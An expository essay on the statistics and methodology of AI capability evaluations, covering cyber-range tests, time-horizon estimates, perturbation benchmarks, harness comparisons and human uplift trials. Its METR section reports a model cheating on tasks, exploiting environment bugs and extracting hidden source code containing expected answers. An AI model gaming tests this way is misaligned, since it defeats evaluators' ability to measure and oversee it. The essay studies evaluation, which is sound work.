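Some scientists want a stricter rule because people so readily see minds in machines. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states the rule as saying that behavioural tests are no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the AI has or lacks it. One suggested reason is that a system can understand its words only if they are connected to things in the world. Rushing argues that the rule absurdly implies that failing the test is evidence that the AI has the theoretical feature.

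An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the feature. Without it, the model can't have the ability. With it, the chance of the ability is 40% before the test and 80% after a success. The overall chance of the ability before the test is therefore 20%. For a success to leave that figure unchanged, it must lower the chance of the feature to 25%, because 25% of 80% is 20%. A failure must then raise the chance of the feature above 50%.

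Rushing recommends abandoning the rule, and this seems right, but some successes, like those of Clever Hans, are still very weak evidence of an ability.

### Ten attempts on one network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Its aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

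The three successes are very unlikely to be blind luck. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of 32 steps, and only one try at each, would finish about once in four billion attempts. Real attacks allow retries, but completing so many dependent steps would still be very hard without some relevant skill. A flaw in the simulation is a more plausible explanation. An evaluator could rule it out by reading the records of the three runs and checking that the model broke in by the means the simulation was meant to test.

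Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the model's success rate, by a standard exact method. If AISI had seen 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21% to 40%. Both intervals apply only to this network, with this harness and a limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They don't cover a second network, because all the attempts are on the same one.

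For an average over *k* items with *r* runs on each, the variance of the chance error is

σ²(items)/k + σ²(runs)/(k × r)

Here σ²(items) is the variance of the true success rates between items, and σ²(runs) is the average variance between runs on the same item. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the model's true success rates on networks of this kind average 30%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the evaluator picks networks at random. (These numbers are invented.) The typical error in estimating the 30% would be:

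| Test | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One network, 10 runs | 10 | 28 points |
| One network, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 25 points |
| Ten networks, one run each | 10 | 14 points |

Ten runs on ten networks would therefore be better evidence about networks in general than a thousand runs on one. The 32 steps can't replace more networks, since they all belong to the same one and later steps depend on earlier ones. The model's average of 22 completed steps, against 16 for the next best model, shows how far it usually got on this network.

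AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems on its own, once it has access to the network. It added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The three runs support the conclusion well if it means that the model can attack some weakly defended systems, but one network is too little evidence if it means that the model would often succeed against them.

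In the same evaluation, the model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so AISI did not treat the result as evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial technology.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six is only weak evidence of improvement on the first network, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative, because no model had completed it before. AISI notes that such jumps don't always require a new release, so a claim about "Claude Mythos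 Preview" should specify the checkpoint tested.

### Three time horizons for one model

Most of the uncertainty in the AISI case was about whether the successes would recur, but in another evaluation it was about what should count as a success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, which METR calls cheating. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

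The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

A smaller invented example shows why the order is expected. Suppose a model attempts one item ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the evaluator discards those runs. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have succeeded in none, some or all of those four runs, so its honest rate for these ten runs would be between 40% and 80%. The 67% is right only if the model would have done as well in those four runs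 as in the other six. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 67% is too high.

Harding and Sharadin's account seems to recommend discarding the runs, since a model that extracts the expected answer isn't attempting the intended task. But discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

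METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's abilities in software and research tasks are not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

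A run in which the model cheats can still be a success at something else. Finding hidden source code takes skill, which might matter to someone worried about computer security, but it isn't evidence that the model can write the software the task asked for. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the rate of cheating may not carry over to another harness.

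### What a finite number of tests can guarantee

More items and honest runs would make both results more informative, but there are mathematical limits to what any number of tests can guarantee. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a capability as a summary of a model's performance over a whole family of tasks, such as its average success or its worst result. This definition leaves out what causes the successes, so a guarantee about a capability in this sense isn't a guarantee about a causal capacity.

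Claims about averages are easier to support. If the tests are a random sample from the target population, the number needed depends on the precision and confidence the evaluator wants, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the model works. By a standard formula, 738 tests are enough to estimate any model's success rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

An evaluator may need the average for each of several populations, such as the problems that different schools set. If the populations have nothing in common, Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests must grow in proportion to the number of populations, *m*. If they overlap, an evaluator can draw one sample and reweight the results for each population. The number of tests is then at most proportional to

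(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. V measures how badly the best single sampling plan fits the population that it fits worst:

V = min over q of [max over i of χ²(pᵢ, q)]

Here pᵢ is the mix of cases in population *i*, q is the mix in the sample, and χ² is the average of (pᵢ/q − 1)² over the sample. For example, suppose 80% of one school's problems are short and 50% of another's are, and the schools' problems differ only in this proportion. The best sample is 65% short, and V is only 0.10, so one sample serves both schools almost as well as it would serve one. If *m* populations don't overlap at all, 1 + V equals *m*, and sharing a sample saves nothing.

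Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable, provided no population gives much weight to cases that the sampling plan almost never selects. Their method assumes that the evaluator knows the mix of cases in every population, but a developer testing a homework helper rarely knows this.

Worst-case claims are much harder to support. Suppose the claim is that a model can add any two numbers below about a million (2²⁰), which gives about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible pairs. Wu and colleagues compare a model that never fails with one that fails only on a block of W consecutive inputs at a random position. If the evaluator runs T tests and T × W is no more than a quarter of all the inputs, there is at least a 75% chance that every test misses the block and both models get identical results. With a million tests, this holds for a block of up to about 275,000 failures.

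Those failures make up about one in four million of the pairs, so they would hardly affect the average, but they would still make it false that the model can add any two numbers in the range. The strict rule of contextual unanimity has the same difficulty.

The proof concerns Boolean circuits, simple computing systems that turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or no. Circuits of modest size can fail in this way, so the result doesn't depend on extremely complex models. It assumes that the evaluator can see only inputs and outputs, not the system's workings. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for the neural networks behind language models, but they haven't proved this.

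A few tests can support a general claim when a system's structure links the untested cases to the tested ones. A parity function, for example, outputs whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, the chance that it computes the wrong one and still passes 20 random tests is at most about one in a million.

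The impossibility result applies to guarantees that hold for every possible model in the class. A million correct sums can still be good evidence that a model adds correctly, if there is reason to think that its errors aren't concentrated in one small block. That reason has to come from knowing how the model works or how its errors are usually distributed, not from the test scores alone. Evidence that one procedure produces all the answers would be especially useful.

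### What one genuine success establishes

One genuine success shows that the model can sometimes do this item in this harness, which refutes any claim that it can't or that no AI model can. For example, the first completion of AISI's network refuted the claim that a 32-step attack was beyond every model. Ten failures wouldn't have shown as easily that the model can't do the item, since a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the outcome.

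A single success is very weak evidence about how often a model will succeed. If a model succeeds on its only attempt, we can rule out with 95% confidence only success rates below 5%. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, we can rule out only rates below about 0.5%. If the success required a capacity in Cartwright's sense, the model had that capacity in this case, but the success does not show whether the capacity makes the same contribution elsewhere.

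People also use the word "can" in stronger and weaker senses. If a capability requires success at least half the time, a model that completes a network in 3 of 10 attempts probably lacks that capability. AISI's phrase "at least capable" makes sense only if "capable" has a weaker meaning.

The weaker reading is often the right one for security. An attacker who can try five times, with a 30% chance each time and no penalty for failure, has an 83% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt were 7% or 65%, the ends of the interval for AISI's result, the chance of at least one success would be about 30% or over 99%, respectively. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures. A child who asks a homework helper with the same 30% success rate only once, and trusts the answer, has just a 30% chance of getting a correct one.

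## Matching the cases that are compared

To find out whether arithmetic training produced a particular success, an evaluator would have to rerun the same attempt without the training and with nothing else changed. Usually the evaluator instead has two groups of runs that differ in several ways. If the trained model got mostly short problems and the untrained model mostly long ones, the gap between their scores could come from the training, the problem length or both.

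### What an ideal comparison establishes

In Cartwright's formulation, Mill's method of difference requires both groups to have the same distribution of every cause of the outcome, except for the factor under study and its effects. Only then is a gap in success certain to come from the factor.

The condition applies to whole groups, so a problem in one group doesn't need a counterpart in the other. If length is the only other cause of success, two sets of 200 different problems match when each has 160 short problems and 40 long ones. With more than one other cause, the combinations have to match too. For example, both groups could have long problems in half their runs and a calculator in half, but still differ because one has the calculator mainly for long problems and the other mainly for short ones.

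According to Cartwright, even a perfectly matched study shows only that the factor, administered as it was in the study, caused the outcome in some members of the group studied. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems when the prompt contains no worked example and 70 when it contains one. (This example and any others below without a source are invented.) If chance plays no part, the worked example enabled the model to solve at least 20 problems it would otherwise have failed. It may have helped on 35 and hurt on 15, which would also give a total of 70.

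### Pairs of items that differ in one feature

Evaluators can match items closely by writing two versions of each one. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) builds 677 such pairs from *GSM8K*, a popular set of school word problems. In 341 pairs only the characters' names differ, and in 336 only the way of writing numbers differs, such as "60%" and "60 percent". A pair counts as a "flip" when a model solves the original and fails the variant. Evaluators also need to count the opposite case, where a model fails the original and solves the variant. If a model loses eight problems out of 100 and gains eight others, its flip rate is 8%, but its accuracy hasn't changed.

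The best-known experiment of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Every version of a problem needed the same solution steps, yet one small model, Gemma2-9B, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of its scores on the new versions, which could mean that the originals had leaked into the training data.

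Changing only the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names. In a separate test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the baker problem, for example, it might say how many bags she had filled the day before. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. They hypothesised that the models of the time couldn't reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, had a negligible drop in accuracy between the original problems and the versions with changed names and numbers.

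Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the models, using a statistical method that gives each of the 100 templates its own level of difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change, even before any correction for testing 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions had systematically larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. The edit therefore made the arithmetic harder as well as making the problems unfamiliar.

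To separate these two changes, they measured the size of the numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum covers the whole numbers written as digits in the problem. The baker problem contains 14, 6 and 5, so its γ is 2.6, and changing 14 bags to 140 raises it to 3.6. Once the analysis took γ into account, the difference between original and new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For one model, phi-2, the difference also disappeared when it could write a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had set the problems up correctly but calculated badly.

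The reanalysis is a good reason to doubt the broad conclusion about reasoning. It doesn't show that the drops were zero, since a study with 100 templates can easily miss a small drop. The models it covers are also all fairly small, and none is recent.

Stronger models seem to do better on such tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied several kinds of edit to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given distracting context, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of format and wording. The 65% figure from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how strong models perform now.

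GSM-Symbolic usually changes a problem's final answer along with its numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates variants that keep the same final answer, so they need no new answer key. However, a model that has memorised 89 from the original baker problem could then answer the variant correctly without doing the calculation.

### What else an edit changes

An edit meant to change one feature of a case always changes something else as well, if only the words, so it can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to that feature. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 919 clinical cases from a medical exam benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the patient's gender was switched, and in 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased and the gender was left alone. These rates are statistically indistinguishable,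 so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with a change in the text that expresses it. They compare the edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, to test whether the edit has a larger effect. When they applied this method to an earlier study, which had found that medical advice from language models was sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. They did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the method can detect real effects.

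Two edits can change a model's answers equally often but differ in the direction of the change. Suppose that switching the patient's gender changes 15 answers in 100, always towards a less serious diagnosis, while paraphrasing changes 15 in no consistent direction. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the direction of the shift where the edit has an obvious opposite, as a gender swap does. They also recommend checking the probability the model gives each answer, since these probabilities can shift substantially without changing the answer.

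A paraphrase is only one possible baseline, and it can change the meaning of the original question. *FormInv* checked an existing benchmark called MathCheck and found a paraphrase with the wrong meaning in 4 of its 129 groups. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In FormInv's own data, 47% of one type of automatically generated paraphrase had the wrong meaning. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) proposes auditing the variants before attributing a failure to the model, because the cause may instead be an invalid edit or software that misread the answer. A suite of several thousand pairs may be too large for people to audit in full.

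### Which versions to compare

A single matched pair shows the effect of one change, but an evaluator needs a series of matched problems to draw a response curve. Voudouris and colleagues give a simple hypothetical example for arithmetic, where the evaluator varies the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Performance might drop suddenly beyond a certain number of steps, or decline gradually as the numbers get longer.

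Carrying is difficult to vary on its own. Changing 23 + 34 to 23 + 39 introduces a carry, but it also changes a digit and the answer. The evaluator can include a third sum, 23 + 36, which changes the same digit without introducing a carry. If the model does worse on 23 + 39 than on 23 + 36, and the same happens with many similar triples, carrying is a likely reason.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Beyond Local Accuracy* which versions of a test item an evaluator needs to distinguish different ways of answering. Their items are small logic problems, each with the answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A simplified example might state that all bakers get up early and that Ann is a baker, then ask whether Ann gets up early. The answer is "true". One edit replaces the fact about Ann's job with an unrelated one, so the answer becomes "unknown". A sham edit adds that Bob owns a boat,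 which leaves the answer unchanged.

Luo and colleagues wrote seven policies, which are fixed rules for answering, not real models. The ideal policy always follows the logic. One of the others never changes its answer after an edit, another changes it after any edit, and the rest depend on which letter stands for "true" or on how the evaluator collects the answer. All seven give the same answers to the basic items, so adding more basic items would not distinguish them.

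They then considered the original problem and both edits, with all six ways of assigning the letters A, B and C to the three answers. They also used two ways of collecting an answer, letting the model write a letter or picking the letter it gives the highest probability. This makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 observations for each problem, which together separate all seven policies. Two of these observations, a written answer after an edit that changes the solution and a probability-based answer after a sham edit, are enough to tell the ideal policy from the other six. A longer list of policies might require more observations.

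Luo and colleagues also tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the basic items was 62.0%, but the models met the full standard only 32.4% of the time. That standard required a model to answer the original problem correctly, give the new answer after a real edit and keep its answer after a sham edit. Part of this gap is expected, because three requirements are harder to meet than one. If a model had an independent 62% chance of getting each of the original and edited problems right, it would get both right only 38% of the time, even before the sham edit.

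Their smaller pilot is more informative about what went wrong. When the models had answered the original correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of sham edits but gave the new correct answer after only 16.8% of real ones. But the new answer was always "unknown", so the models may have been reluctant to give it. The two kinds of edit were also poorly matched, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Real edits replaced a fact and sham edits added one, so the edits differed in length and wording.

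### Matching the models

Two models being compared should have the same test items, tools and compute budget, and the same exposure to the items in training. Published comparisons often ignore the compute budget. For example, *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* describes GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 with tools and extra parallel computation. The Pro version scores 57.2%, 15.8 points higher than GPT-5.5, but leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5". *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%.

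Exposure is harder to equalise, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, but matched items can help. Suppose model A scores 90% on published problems and 78% on fresh versions of them, while model B scores 82% and 80%. Model A leads by eight points on the published problems but trails by two on the fresh ones. Any slight extra difficulty in the fresh versions should affect both models, so it is a poor explanation for A's much larger drop. It could still explain the drop if the fresh versions use larger numbers and A, like phi-2, is unusually bad with them.

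To explain why one model does better than another, a researcher has to match how the models were trained as well as how they were tested. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses the finding that newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could be responsible, but developers have also tuned their training data more and more towards benchmark tasks. The two effects are hard to separate because both changes happened over the same years and developers often keep their data secret. The ideal study would train the same large model twice, changing only one thing, but this is usually too expensive. Researchers can afford to do this with small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

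### One model in two harnesses

A comparison from September 2026 shows how much results can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

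The widely reported scores were 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the adapter. These are the best results in each harness, and they come from different settings for reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for every setting, so it is possible to match on effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
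| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Each row compares the same model on the same games at the same effort. The gaps are large and all in the same direction, which is strong evidence that the adapter raises Astra's score. The comparison doesn't show whether the preserved reasoning or the condensed conversations contributed more to the increase. To find out, ARC Prize would need to test harnesses that each have only one of these features.

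Comparisons with other models had a more serious flaw. According to the technology news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra's lead is about 55 points instead of 92. With both in the adapter, its lead would depend on Sol's score, ranging from 30 points if Sol scored 70% to 90 points if Sol scored 10%.

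ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as different tests. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter tests how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels.

Using the same harness doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the harness discards hidden reasoning, a model that relies on it may perform much worse, while one that writes full notes may be affected little. As with prompts, an evaluator making a claim about what the models can do should run each in its best harness, while a company with an existing system should compare them in the harness it already uses.

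A harness can also perform part of the task. ARC Prize describes the adapter as only preserving and condensing what the model has already produced, which is closer to letting a player remember than to giving hints. ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and warns against comparing them with the human results because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

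### Why complete matching is out of reach

Suppose success on a word problem might depend on ten conditions with two values each, such as whether the problem is short or long and whether a calculator is available. These make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A suite with 30 items for each combination would need 30,720 items, and an eleventh condition would double that. Even then, the results for any one combination would be as imprecise as those for the 20 topics discussed earlier.

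The method of difference requires both groups to have the same mix of features, but they don't have to cover every combination. If an evaluator writes 500 problems and edits each one to make a second version, the two groups match on every feature that the edit leaves alone, including features nobody has thought of. The result is an average effect over those 500 problems, so it could miss a rare combination in which the effect is reversed.

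If the evaluator suspects particular conditions, it makes sense to cross only those. Three conditions make eight combinations, which need 240 items at 30 each. This works well if the suspicions are right. An evaluator who can't write twins can adjust the results statistically, as Długosz and colleagues did for large numbers. But an adjustment accounts only for what the evaluator has measured, and Długosz and colleagues point out that γ ignores fractions and carrying.

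Unknown causes are a bigger problem when an evaluator compares models, because the evaluator can't edit one published model into another. Random assignment balances unknown causes on average, but nobody can randomly assign an architecture to a model that already exists.

### Matching on too much

Some differences between the groups should be left unmatched. Cartwright's condition exempts the effects of the factor under study, such as the tar that smoking leaves in the lungs. Suppose arithmetic training helps with the baker problem and similar ones only by improving the multiplication. The model gets the product right in 50% of runs before training and 90% after. Both before and after training, it reaches the right final answer in 90% of runs with a correct product and 5% of runs with an incorrect one.

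| | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct product | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Runs with a wrong product | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| All runs | 47.5% | 81.5% | 34 points |

An evaluator who matched the runs on whether the product was correct would conclude that the training was useless, although it added 34 points. Matching on the product's correctness would be right only for a narrower question, such as whether the training also improved the addition that follows.

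Comparing only the runs with a correct product can make helpful training look harmful. If the untrained model gets the product right only on easy problems, while the trained model also gets it right on hard ones, then the trained model's runs with a correct product include more hard problems. That alone may lower its success rate among those runs.

It is reasonable to give two models the same limit on tokens or money, but not to compare only runs that used the same amount, because a better model may need less. ARC Prize reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, counting only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved both with and without it. The figure is fair for those cases, but it leaves out the games that Astra solved only with the adapter, where the adapter mattered most.

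Whether to adjust for a feature can also depend on the claim. In GSM-Symbolic, rewriting the problems made the numbers larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic, so Długosz and colleagues were right to remove the effect of number size. A teacher who wants to know how well a model will do on newly written homework with equally large numbers should look at the unadjusted drop.

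## Randomised trials of people helped by a model

Researchers can test claims about what a model enables people to do, such as that it helps beginners with laboratory work or makes programmers faster, by randomly choosing who gets to use it. The result of such an uplift test depends on the people as well as the model.

### What random assignment balances

Suppose each person *i* in a trial has two possible results, Yᵢ(1) with the model and Yᵢ(0) without it, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The average effect for the N people in the trial is

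average effect = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Nobody can observe the same person's result both with and without the model. An evaluator can reset a language model and give it the same problem again, but a person who has done a task once has learned from it. If a coin toss decides who gets the model, patient people and people with steady hands are equally likely to end up in either group, and the same is true of causes nobody has thought of. Averaged over all possible coin tosses, the difference between the groups' average results equals the model's average effect. Random assignment therefore approximates the method of difference, and evaluators don't need to list the other causes.

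Random assignment can still produce uneven groups. In the biology trial described below, 12 people in the group with models had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the other group. About 3% of random assignments would split 15 people at least that unevenly. The researchers compared the groups on more than 20 characteristics, so one imbalance of this size isn't surprising. Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, stress that randomisation doesn't equalise everything except the treatment, so researchers still have to think about other causes of the outcome.

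Deaton and Cartwright also point out that a trial's estimate applies only to its sample, and that extending it to anyone else needs justification. In a trial of an AI model, the sample includes the tasks, the model version and the period as well as the people.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models beforehand. They then worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a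 known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that models would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%. The interval rules out a gain that large, but not a small one. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

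The results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models, with higher success on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, even in a one-sided test for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. But this comparison could be misleading if having a model affected who kept attending, because random assignment balanced only the original groups.

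After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a Bayesian analysis with partial pooling. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without a model, about 28% would succeed with one, with a 95% range of about 15% to 52%. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though the raw success rate was lower with models, because the analysis also drew on the other tasks. The estimate for a "typical" task is extrapolated from only five tasks, which the researchers chose.

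People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 intermediate and final steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards the earlier ones.

Mid-2025 models are more likely to give novices like these a modest benefit than none, and are unlikely to give them a very large one. The trial provides no direct evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, which would help them get more out of the same model. But experts may have less to gain, since they can do more of the work unaided.

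The trial is also a poor guide to later models. The available models changed even during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. A later model might help more by giving fewer wrong answers. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

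### Who was helped

A model with an average effect of zero may still have helped some people, if it misled as many others. The biology trial leaves similar uncertainty about individuals. If its success rates for growing cells, 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, were free of chance error, then access to models made the difference between failure and success for at least 13.6% of people. The share could be as high as 44.7%, which is everyone who would have failed without models, but models would then also have caused about 31% to fail. On the core sequence, models could have helped up to 5.2% of people, even though the overall success rate was slightly lower with them.

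Researchers can look for the people who benefited by dividing the groups, for example into those with more and less biology experience, but this works badly in small trials. The standard error of the overall gap in growing cells was about 8 points. It would be about 11 points within each half of the sample and about 16 points, twice the original figure, for the difference between the halves. The benefits in the two halves would have to differ by about 30 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Estimating that difference as precisely as the overall effect would take four times as many people.

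Hong and colleagues tested for such differences only in growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. They did not find that the benefit depended significantly on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of language models. This is very weak evidence that the benefit was the same for everyone. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the models' estimated effect on the odds of success was multiplied by 0.68, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.36. That much extra experience might have reduced the effect by about two thirds or increased it by about a third. A significant result would have needed checking in a new trial, because several tests on a small sample easily produce a false positive.

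People who used the models more weren't significantly more successful either. But participants chose how much to use them, so this comparison wasn't randomised. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR researchers randomised tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

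Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, which largely cancels out differences in skill between them. The design makes good use of a small sample, but a claim about experienced developers in general still rests on 16 people. Each did about 15 tasks, so the effect on any one developer is also very uncertain.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so the developers' impressions were a poor substitute for measurement.

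Becker and colleagues say that the result doesn't imply that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this one. They cite earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, though on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. METR (2025) was concerned that people would overgeneralise from the slowdown, particularly because its other research showed AI systems completing tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true, because a model may do well on a self-contained task but slow down someone who knows a huge project very well and has to meet its strict standards.

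In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

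AI seems to have gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, but METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any change. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

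Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer keeps those 40 out of a trial, the trial will correctly find no saving on the other 60, but it won't measure the saving on the tasks where AI is useful. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup.

When developers drop tasks after random assignment, the completed tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who did other work while an AI agent was running.

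Task selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks and large open-ended ones, on which AI might have saved more time. The developer also thought that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

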